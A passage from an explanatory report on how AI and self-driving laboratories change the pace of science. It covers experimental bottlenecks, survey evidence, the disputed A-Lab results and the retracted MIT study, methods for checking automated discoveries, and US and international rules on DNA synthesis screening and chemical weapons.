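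The 38 to 41% is also a share of working hours, which can be very different from a share of calendar time. A 12-hour furnace cycle may take up ten minutes of a chemist's day, but the result still takes 12 hours. Experiments can therefore delay a project by much more than the hours people spend on them.

### What the law leaves out

The time spent on experiments, 60% of the project in the example, can also shrink because AI can reduce the number of experiments needed. Published acceleration factors for algorithms that choose experiments have a median of 6, but the few comparisons with people gave about 1.3. If everything else were instantaneous, the project would finish 2.2 times as fast with a factor of 1.3 and ten times as fast with a factor of 6.

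Amdahl's law describes the time one project takes, but a laboratory can run several at once. Suppose a laboratory has equipment for five projects but only enough researchers for two. If AI took over all the work outside the experiments, the laboratory could run all five, and each would finish 1.67 times as fast. Its output would rise by a factor of 2.5 × 1.67, or about 4.2. The gain from parallel projects ends when all the equipment is in use.

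Simulation can replace some tests. If reliable calculations replaced half of the experiments in the example, the limit would rise from 1.67 to 3.33. But the calculations have to be right about the candidates that matter, and for Google's myoglobin aptamers they weren't.

Other omissions make the law too optimistic. If AI proposes more candidates without improving their quality, false hits take up laboratory time that real ones need. A confirmed result must also go through manufacturing, safety tests or clinical trials before anyone can use it. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* states that many parts of speeding up drug development have more to do with policy and operations than with scientific capability.

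### Cheap and costly checks

AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, including the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow. Mathematics suits AI partly because answers can be easy to check. A computer can verify each step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Fang, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) contrast this with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

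How long a check takes determines whether an AI system can succeed by making many guesses. If one proposal in 1,000 is right, a search needs about 1,000 checks on average to find a correct one. That takes 17 minutes for a mathematician who can check one proposal a second, and 48 days for a laboratory that tests 21 samples a day, the rate of the A-Lab's first campaign. If better reasoning made one proposal in 100 right, the mathematician would save 15 minutes and the laboratory 43 days. Good judgement about what to try therefore saves much more time when tests are slow.

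A laboratory test is also less conclusive than a formal proof that passes the checker, which establishes exactly the theorem it states. A diffraction pattern may fit several structures, and a synthesis may fail because the recipe was bad, even if the material can be made. An AI system that learns from laboratory tests therefore gets fewer results and less information from each one.

Mathematical results also take work to check. Someone must confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, and people still want to understand the proof. Thang Luong led Google DeepMind's proof-writing system, Aletheia, which solved six of ten unpublished research problems in a one-week challenge in February 2026. In the company's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), he warns of "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them.

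Materials science falls between mathematics and medicine in how quickly results can be checked. Robots can mix and bake powders overnight. But James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall for *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that automated laboratories can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Animal experiments are much harder to automate. Cells also need time to grow and reactions need time to finish, even in an automated laboratory.

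*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that AI will speed up some fields more than others, depending on how well each field removes its checking bottleneck. In Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), Mihai Codreanu, an economist at Google, similarly expects faster gains where researchers can test a hypothesis entirely on a computer, although large simulations and good data also cost money.

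### What 637 scientists reported

The best survey evidence comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech that surveyed 637 active scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. As Hall reports, about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. Nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, and the share was closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering.

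Scientists who saved time with AI saved just under seven hours a week on average, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). But 46% of them spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking the AI's output, which is more than an hour and 45 minutes for someone who saves seven hours. Codreanu told Gamble that in the physical sciences this checking often is the experiment, so the time spent on verification and the laboratory bottleneck are the same problem.

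These answers fit the prediction that making ideas easier to generate leads to queues for tests. They don't show that AI caused the queues, because a scientist's backlog can also grow when funding falls or equipment breaks. The researchers recruited participants through online panels, so heavy AI users may be overrepresented. They also did not measure the quality of the waiting hypotheses. Codreanu thinks many are worth testing, but delays in testing weak ideas would not slow discovery much.

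About half of the scientists also said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. Safer projects could produce results sooner, but those results could be less important. Neither a backlog count nor Amdahl's law can measure this trade-off.

### A shortage of tests or a shortage of ideas

Some argue that physical tests will limit the gain from AI. Google DeepMind writes that AI agents make hypotheses abundant and easy to produce while testing stays slow, and concludes that in much of science "the lab sets the pace". Yang takes the same view of materials research. Both therefore recommend that governments build more laboratories.

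The opposing view is that science is limited mainly by a lack of good ideas. Andrew Beam, chief technology officer of Lila Sciences, a start-up that builds AI for scientific reasoning, told Scientific American that most Nobel-level discoveries are "intelligence-limited". Beam argues that most Nobel Prizes in biology rewarded people who connected separate areas of the field, and that brute force produces a slightly better drug but not the next breakthrough.

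The disagreement is partly about what the experiments are for. Suppose experiments take up 60% of the example project's time, with 50 percentage points going to exploring wrong answers and 10 to confirming the right one. An AI with perfect judgement would eliminate the exploration, and if everything except confirmation were instantaneous, the project would finish ten times as fast. If confirmation alone took 50 points, the project could go at most twice as fast. Beam's argument is therefore strongest for projects with a lot of exploration. Better judgement doesn't reduce the testing needed to confirm that a battery survives 1,000 cycles.

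#### Evidence that better ideas save tests

One example Google DeepMind gives is from Co-Scientist, its system of agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés's team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of bacteria spreads antibiotic resistance. It found that some of these bacteria acquire tails from viruses and use them to move between host species. Before the team published this, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five explanations, and the top-ranked one matched the team's finding.

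Co-Scientist's first choice was an impressive match for the team's experimental result, and having that suggestion early could have saved years of exploration. But the team knew the answer was right only because it had already done the experiments. Without them, the suggestion would have been one of five untested possibilities. The case shows that AI can shorten the search for a hypothesis, but not how long proving one would have taken.

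The second example tested new predictions. Gary Peltz at Stanford was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. Peltz chose two drugs and Co-Scientist chose three. In human liver cells, neither of Peltz's choices helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the fibrosis. With only five drugs, this is weak evidence that Co-Scientist is better at choosing them. If the five had been divided at random, Co-Scientist's three would have included both effective drugs 30% of the time. A result in cells also doesn't show that a drug would work in patients.

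Lila says it developed an experimental cell therapy for cancer at about 1% of the cost of the leading effort. Scientific American notes that this claim comes from the company's own case study and that nobody has independently confirmed it.

In the yeast experiments at Chalmers, by contrast, the system's well-informed hypotheses predicted the direction of the effects no better than chance. Six clear effects are too few to judge AI reasoning in general, but they show that a plausible hypothesis can still need testing.

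#### Evidence that tests are the limit

The survey supports the view that testing limits the pace of progress, though it covers ordinary research and provides little evidence about breakthroughs. Industrial results so far are also modest. According to Scientific American, Roche said that AI had helped it develop a cancer drug candidate 25% faster than conventional methods. That is a speed-up of 1.25 times if Roche meant speed, or about 1.33 times if it meant time saved, and it applies only to work before clinical trials.

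Scientists seem to want help with both. 新智元 reports that generating ideas and collecting data were the two most important needs in Anthropic's survey of 528 researchers. So far, AI has helped least with some of this work. Collecting data takes 28.6% of research time but accounts for only 11.5% of scientific conversations with Claude, while writing takes 16% of the time and accounts for 32% of the conversations.

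Good tests can also produce better ideas. In the aptamer project, controls showed that many of the second round's designs stuck to almost anything. The agents worked out why, changed their designs, and raised the hit rate from 3.7% to 33.5%. Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, told Scientific American that researchers who get answers quickly stay engaged and ask different questions. Brad Ringeisen, who directs the Innovative Genomics Institute in California, wants better models of disease instead of many more experiments with the same failure rate. But he says such models need better data first, and points out that the protein-structure model AlphaFold succeeded because it had a large and carefully curated dataset.

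For most laboratory projects, the evidence at present better supports the view that testing limits the speed of research. Measurements of queues and working hours support this view, whereas the evidence that reasoning can replace many tests consists of a few examples, mostly from companies that build or sell the systems involved. Beam may still be right about major discoveries, because they are rare and a better way of making them would not show up in a survey of weekly working time or an average speed-up.

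### The study that MIT disowned

One study seemed to provide the missing measurement for six months, until the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) said its data could not be trusted. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an MIT doctoral student in economics, posted the preprint, "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation", in November 2024. It described an AI tool for discovering materials at a US company with more than 1,000 researchers. The paper claimed that teams with the tool produced 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and created 17% more product innovations than teams without it, as reported in The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*.

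These numbers mattered to the debate because, if the rise in materials had led to patents and products, AI's candidates would have been passing tests in a real industrial laboratory. The paper spread quickly through the press and the research literature, although no journal had published it. Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, had championed it.

In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials science raised questions about Toner-Rodgers's preprint, according to *Radiologists use AI to automate tasks, not jobs*. Acemoglu and Autor took their concerns to MIT, which began a confidential review in early February. On 16 May MIT published *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), which stated that the university had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. MIT asked for the preprint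 to be withdrawn and contacted *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, where Toner-Rodgers had submitted it. Toner-Rodgers had left the university. MIT did not disclose the outcome of its review, citing student privacy laws.

None of the paper's findings can now serve as evidence, including the 44%, 39% and 17% figures and its account of how the tool changed scientists' work. The same goes for any forecast that relies on those figures. Acemoglu and Autor say that nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussion. Articles from before May 2025 may still repeat them without a warning, though some outlets have added one, as Quanta Magazine did to *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025).

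The paper's collapse leaves AI's effect on materials companies unmeasured, and doesn't show that AI fails to help them. Later surveys and usage data record how scientists spend their time and what they expect, but not how many more materials reach production. For example, 98% of survey respondents in *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. The study covers academics enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers.

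### From a prediction to a material in use

The time from an AI prediction to a material in use has rarely been measured, but the dates of some steps are known. The first step can be quick. Less than a year after Google DeepMind published GNoME's predictions, another group had used them to make new chlorides.

Identifying a sample can take longer than making it. The A-Lab's first campaign took 17 days, but the corrected count came more than two years after the original paper. Some of that delay came from disputes and publishing schedules, not laboratory work, but outsiders who wanted a dependable count still had to wait.

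Getting a material into use takes longer still. Yang puts the average time from laboratory to deployment at 20 years. Suppose discovery and laboratory testing take five of those years, and AI and robots make that work ten times faster. The total would fall to 15.5 years, a 1.29-fold speed-up. To halve the total, the laboratory would also have to speed up the later work, such as finding a cheap manufacturing process and proving that the material lasts.

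### Research on AI, and the loop through materials

Research on AI itself can avoid most of these delays because its experiments run on computers. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) cites Sakana AI's AI Scientist, which goes from an idea to a draft paper entirely in software and focuses on machine-learning experiments for that reason. With Google's Co-Scientist, by contrast, experts still chose which biomedical ideas to test in the laboratory.

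AI research also has a bottleneck, mainly computing. Training runs take time, and processors and electricity are limited. 新智元 quotes an Anthropic researcher who says that writing code is no longer a bottleneck, which leaves only ideas and computing. It also reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Claude improved 1.9 times as fast over the past year as before, with about 80% of the speed-up coming from Claude itself. The evidence behind such estimates is hard to examine. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

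A fast rise in AI capability doesn't imply an equally fast rise in new materials. An AI model can help build a better model without waiting for furnace experiments. The better model may propose better compounds, but a laboratory must still make and test them.

Better materials could eventually speed up AI in return by helping to relieve the shortage of computing. They could make chips faster or more efficient, and better batteries, catalysts or superconductors could make electricity cheaper or easier to store. Yang names two-dimensional materials for future semiconductors and mentions a $100 million US programme for self-driving laboratories that search for semiconductor materials.

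The problem is the long delay between a material's discovery and its use. At the historical average of about 20 years, a material that a laboratory discovers in 2026 would enter use around 2046, and even if AI halved the delay, it would still be 2036. A coating or additive that fits existing factories might arrive sooner, while a new transistor material would need new production methods and long reliability tests. Energy applications can take even longer. Yang lists YBCO, the superconductor used to test the A-Lab's recipe planner, as a 1990s innovation that made high-temperature superconductors available for fusion, and fusion power plants are still in development.

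AI can already improve chips without discovering new materials. Google DeepMind says that AlphaEvolve, an agent that searches for better algorithms, has helped design Google's next generation of AI processors. A better circuit layout can use materials that factories already know how to handle, so it can reach users sooner than an improvement that depends on a new compound.

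## Oversight of laboratories that check their own discoveries

Overseers of a self-driving laboratory have two separate jobs: checking whether its results are true and controlling what it makes. The dispute over the A-Lab was about whether its results were true, not about safety. Accurate results don't make a laboratory safe, because it could make a dangerous compound and identify it correctly.

### Why the laboratory needs an outside check

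A closed loop like the A-Lab's tends to keep its false positives, because it tries again after a failure but stops at the first reported success. Suppose a target never forms, but each analysis has a 5% chance of reporting it anyway. If the errors are independent, a laboratory that tries up to five recipes has a 23% chance of recording a false success.

The same team that designed the A-Lab, defined success and wrote the paper also recounted the successes for the correction. That doesn't make the recount wrong, but to be useful, an outside checker needs to use different software and have no interest in a high count.

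### The ironies of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating a job can make the remaining human part harder. Machines take over the routine work and leave people to watch for rare, serious failures. But people learn to handle failures by doing the routine work, so they lose the skill they need when something goes wrong. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) applies this argument to self-driving laboratories. It adds Endsley's (2023) point that people find it harder to understand an AI system's limits as the system becomes more capable and adaptive, although they still have to notice when to step in.

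Suppose an expert reviews 16 samples a day. If the software misreads one sample in five, the expert sees about three errors a day and stays in practice. If it misreads one in 100, the expert sees an error only about once every six working days and may start approving everything.

da Silva and colleagues worry most about young scientists, who may never learn how an instrument behaves when something is off. That kind of knowledge has already mattered. In Google's dye tests, an operator watching a video saw that the pipette tips sat too low, while the agent suspected poor mixing. The critics of the A-Lab could likewise judge a diffraction fit by looking at it.

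The article is an opinion piece and does not measure any loss of skill. One survey it cites even suggests that researchers are becoming warier, though those who worry about errors do not necessarily check for them. Between 2024 and 2025, the share using AI rose from 45% to 62%, and the share worried about invented answers rose from 51% to 64%.

Human review can also miss obvious mistakes. In their article, da Silva and colleagues present the A-Lab as a failure of oversight, then praise a project by Szymanski and colleagues in which people checked every candidate before anyone claimed a discovery. Their reference for that project has the title and lead authors of the original A-Lab paper, but names a different journal. The two examples appear to be the same paper, and neither the reviewers nor the editors caught the mistake.

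### What each remedy would have caught

Publishing the raw data takes little effort, and most other outside checks depend on it. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the A-Lab's diffraction patterns from images of plots because they lacked the original data files. Full machine logs would also record failed runs, retries, software versions and every change to the analysis. At the A-Lab, a log could have shown each point where a disordered structure replaced the predicted one. But someone still has to read the files, which takes time when a log covers several hundred runs.

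Laboratories also need to fix their success criteria in advance. da Silva and colleagues want them to register their models, training data and validation protocols before a high-stakes project starts, as researchers do for clinical trials. For the A-Lab, the validation protocol is the part that would have mattered, because it would have held the team to its own threshold, which seven of the 41 claimed compounds missed. A good protocol would also have specified whether a disordered version counted and which records the team would search before calling a compound new, the two questions behind much of the dispute. Registration doesn't fix a bad criterion, though. A laboratory could register "absent from the Materials Project" as its test of novelty and then pass a compound that chemists have known for decades.

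Blind test samples measure how often the analysis is wrong. An outside group puts materials of known composition into the queue without telling the software or the staff which ones they are. If the analysis misreads 10% of such samples, a set of 20 has an 88% chance of exposing at least one error. Twenty samples are about one day's work at the pace of the A-Lab's first campaign. Blind samples also show whether the human reviewers are still paying attention, which makes them the best answer to Bainbridge's problem. The samples must be hard enough to identify, because software that identifies every mixture of common powders may still mistake a solid solution of magnesium and nickel oxides for an ordered compound.

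One expert can't keep up with a laboratory's daily output, so reviewing a random fraction is more practical than reviewing everything. The laboratory should record its answers before it learns which samples the expert will see. Even a few checks can reveal a widespread problem. Leeman and colleagues judged 18 of 36 diffraction fits to be very poor. An expert who shared their standards and checked five of the 36 at random would have had a 98% chance of finding at least one of the 18. At half an hour each, the five checks would take two and a half hours. So few checks would usually miss rare errors.

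Autonomous laboratories publish few enough claims that outside experts can review all of them. The A-Lab ran 353 recipes but claimed only 41 compounds, so an outside expert could have looked at every claim in less than three working days. Checking novelty would have taken longer because it requires a literature search for each compound.

Having a second laboratory test the result is the strongest check and the most expensive. The second laboratory can first measure the first laboratory's powder, which tests the identification, and then follow the recipe, which tests whether anyone else can make the compound. It needs its own analysis software. Its results can't establish novelty, since a compound that chemists reported in 1970 is just as reproducible as a new one.

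da Silva and colleagues also want journals to adopt checklists covering a model's limitations, the biases in its training data and access to its code. Those items would have done little here. The missing peak in the pattern of Mg₃NiO₄ had nothing to do with code, and a reviewer needed the diffraction data and a list of known phases to see what its absence meant. A checklist for a materials laboratory should ask for those first.

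### Twenty-six months to correct the record

Chemists objected to the A-Lab paper within days, but the correction took about 26 months. In that time, the laboratory could have repeated its 17-day campaign about 45 times, and other researchers could have trained models on the uncorrected results. Disputed corrections need care, which accounts for part of the delay.

da Silva and colleagues see the outcome as evidence that science corrects itself. That is only partly reassuring, because the correction depended on experts who volunteered their time, and they did so for a famous paper in a famous journal. Fewer people will check an ordinary preprint, and there are many more of those. Submissions to ChemRxiv, a preprint server for chemistry, grew from about 1,200 in 2018 to more than 9,600 in 2024. The article blames the A-Lab episode partly on the absence of any mandatory audit before publication.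 It also notes that China's interim rules for generative AI exclude scientific research.

### Rules on what a laboratory may make

Rules on hazardous work mostly depend on the material, the type of experiment or the source of funding, not on whether a person or a robot does it. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated on 16 November, discusses autonomous laboratories but lists no US rule specific to them. It describes three main federal measures for biology.

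| Measure | What it covers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Select Agent Program | Certain biological agents and toxins, with enforceable legal penalties | Does not cover other agents |
| Policy on high-risk life sciences research, July 2026 | Plans to create or modify an agent in ways that meet its definition of dangerous gain of function, including plans based on computer designs | Does not prohibit purely computational work unless an "entity of concern", such as a country of concern, is involved |
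| National policy on nucleic acid synthesis screening, 5 November 2026 | Purchases of synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids, and of benchtop machines that make them, by recipients of federal life sciences funding | Applies through funding, and the detailed standards are still to come |

Under the November policy, these recipients must buy only from certified suppliers that check both the customer and the sequence ordered. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) must write the standards and test protocols. The duties fall on suppliers and customers, but not necessarily on developers of AI design tools.

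US rules for screening nucleic acid synthesis have changed often. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces them from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a condition of federal funding, which an executive order overturned in 2025. The replaced version, described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, dated from April 2024. The order of 5 May 2025 called for it to be revised or replaced, and the new policy came 18 months later.

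The 2024 framework addressed cloud laboratories, which are highly automated and operated remotely by customers through software. According to the Center for Health Security, a cloud laboratory that did not sell synthetic DNA or RNA counted as a customer rather than a provider. It had to buy from suppliers that screened orders, but it did not have a provider's duties under the framework. The Congressional Research Service's summary of the new policy does not mention a separate category for cloud laboratories.

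The clearest gap is that a condition on federal funding does not bind a company that receives none. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that researchers, technologists and former White House officials called in June for mandatory screening. They also asked for screening of orders for synthesis equipment. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would cover every provider that sells to US customers and add audits. The Congressional Research Service lists writing the current policies into law as one option for Congress. It also notes that no federal law gives any agency broad powers over AI, so the safeguards in models that might direct a laboratory still depend largely on the models' developers.

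In chemistry, the main international agreement is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons however they are made. Member states declare relevant activities and accept inspections. In a March report, the OPCW (2026), which implements the convention, warns that automated laboratories could change the signs of weapons-related work. Inspectors have long treated the expertise that such work requires as one of these signs, and the OPCW expects automation and remote access to reduce the need for it on site.

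Advisers to the OPCW recommend that it formally monitor automated laboratories, build the ability to assess them, run exercises based on real uses and identify suitable forms of governance. They also want an up-to-date list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical syntheses, with special attention to those that do not verify their users. Their recommendations, which do not bind laboratories, also include a list of warning signs for national authorities, such as somebody acquiring toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason.

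The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) uses cloud laboratories as an example of a business that existing export controls do not fit well. The controls mainly cover transfers of goods, software and technical knowledge, whereas a cloud laboratory sells the use of equipment that stays where it is.

Ordinary laboratory accidents are a separate problem, and researchers are building their own safeguards against them. da Silva and colleagues list a robotic chemist that works inside a fume hood, a system called Chemist Eye that monitors for hazardous conditions, and Safe-SDL, a framework that sets limits on the planning software. The A-Lab team similarly excluded radioactive and toxic elements from its target list before experiments began.

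### The Genesis Mission and standards for networked laboratories

The Genesis Mission, led by the Department of Energy, is the largest US programme shaping these laboratories. It aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, American Institute of Physics, 2026). A call for applications in March offered $293 million (Nextgov, *Energy opens applications for $293 million in research funding*, 2026). By October the first-year portfolio had reached 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

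The programme's founding document, the White House's *Executive Order 14363—Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), gave the department 240 days, until late July 2026, to review the robotic laboratories at federal research facilities and the technical and operational standards they need. It also calls for provenance tracking, a record of where data and models came from. Its security requirements are more demanding and include strict vetting of users, cybersecurity standards, and compliance with export controls and classification rules. It sets no new limits on which experiments the robots may run, although existing laws still apply.

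The order contains much less about whether results are true. An annual report to the president must describe "measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies", but the order does not require anyone independent to check them. This is a serious omission because the programme has a productivity target. If productivity is measured by publications or prototypes, a false discovery counts towards the target until somebody corrects it.

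Under the Department of Energy's funding call, first-phase teams must demonstrate a research workflow and evaluate quantitatively whether AI gives it an advantage. Suggested measures of success include faster discovery and closer links between data and experiments that validate hypotheses. Second-phase projects can be three to five times as large, so the evaluation affects a lot of money. The call also expects teams to put data and models on a shared platform for other authorised users to find and reuse. This would help other Genesis teams check a result, but an outside critic would need access too.

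One of the call's topics is autonomous laboratories that can spot results current scientific models do not predict and propose testable hypotheses to explain them. These laboratories will need especially good checks, because faulty instruments and bad diffraction fits can also produce surprising results.

Standards for linking laboratories are at an earlier stage. Scientific American describes work by Erwin Gianchandani's team at the National Science Foundation on hardware and software standards, data collection and sharing, and cloud storage for a national system of cloud laboratories. Common data formats would make it much easier for one laboratory to reanalyse another's results, but they would not require anyone to do so, and a correctly formatted file can still contain a misidentified compound.

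### Do physical experiments give overseers time?

Physical experiments look easier to oversee than research that runs entirely on computers. An inspector can count the A-Lab's four furnaces and work out that they can heat at most about 64 samples a day. The laboratory also needs powders, crucibles and people to load them, and biological laboratories have to buy DNA or the machines that make it. Each purchase is a chance to ask who wants the material and why. Physical experiments also often leave a sample that somebody else can measure.

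These advantages help more with controlling what a laboratory makes than with finding out whether its claims are true. A count of furnaces, for example, shows how much a laboratory can do, but not whether its software read the diffraction patterns correctly.

Capacity is also growing. Scientific American reports that the energy secretary opened a $47 million Ginkgo system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in December 2025, and that Ginkgo's cloud laboratory service receives a few new inquiries every day. Yang puts Canada's public and private investment in self-driving laboratories at more than $500 million and wants the US to catch up. The OPCW expects modular equipment and remote operation to spread beyond advanced research centres. Inspectors would then have more sites to know about, and the customers using them may be in another country.

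For now, there are few enough sites to oversee. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* argues that people overstate both the number of these labs and their current danger. Agreeing on rules with a few operators should be easier than with hundreds. A cloud laboratory can even make oversight easier, because one operator receives instructions from many customers and can review them before the robots start.

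The pressure to go faster is harder to deal with because expert review is the easiest step to cut. Unlike removing a furnace, removing the reviewer does not lower a laboratory's output and may raise it. Michael Witherell, who directs Berkeley Lab, told Scientific American that the lab's job is to show that AI can double the pace of science, and that "we need to go faster than China". Da Silva and colleagues argue that policy already rewards AI-driven productivity while underfunding the slow work of validation. Zhang writes that Darío Gil, who leads the Genesis Mission, disputes reports that the department is diverting other research funds to it.

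A 12-hour furnace run helps oversight only if someone uses the time to check something, or if a rule makes the laboratory wait. Screening of DNA orders creates such a wait, because the supplier has to check the customer and the sequence before filling the order. The nearest equivalent for a claimed discovery is a journal's peer review, which the original A-Lab paper passed.
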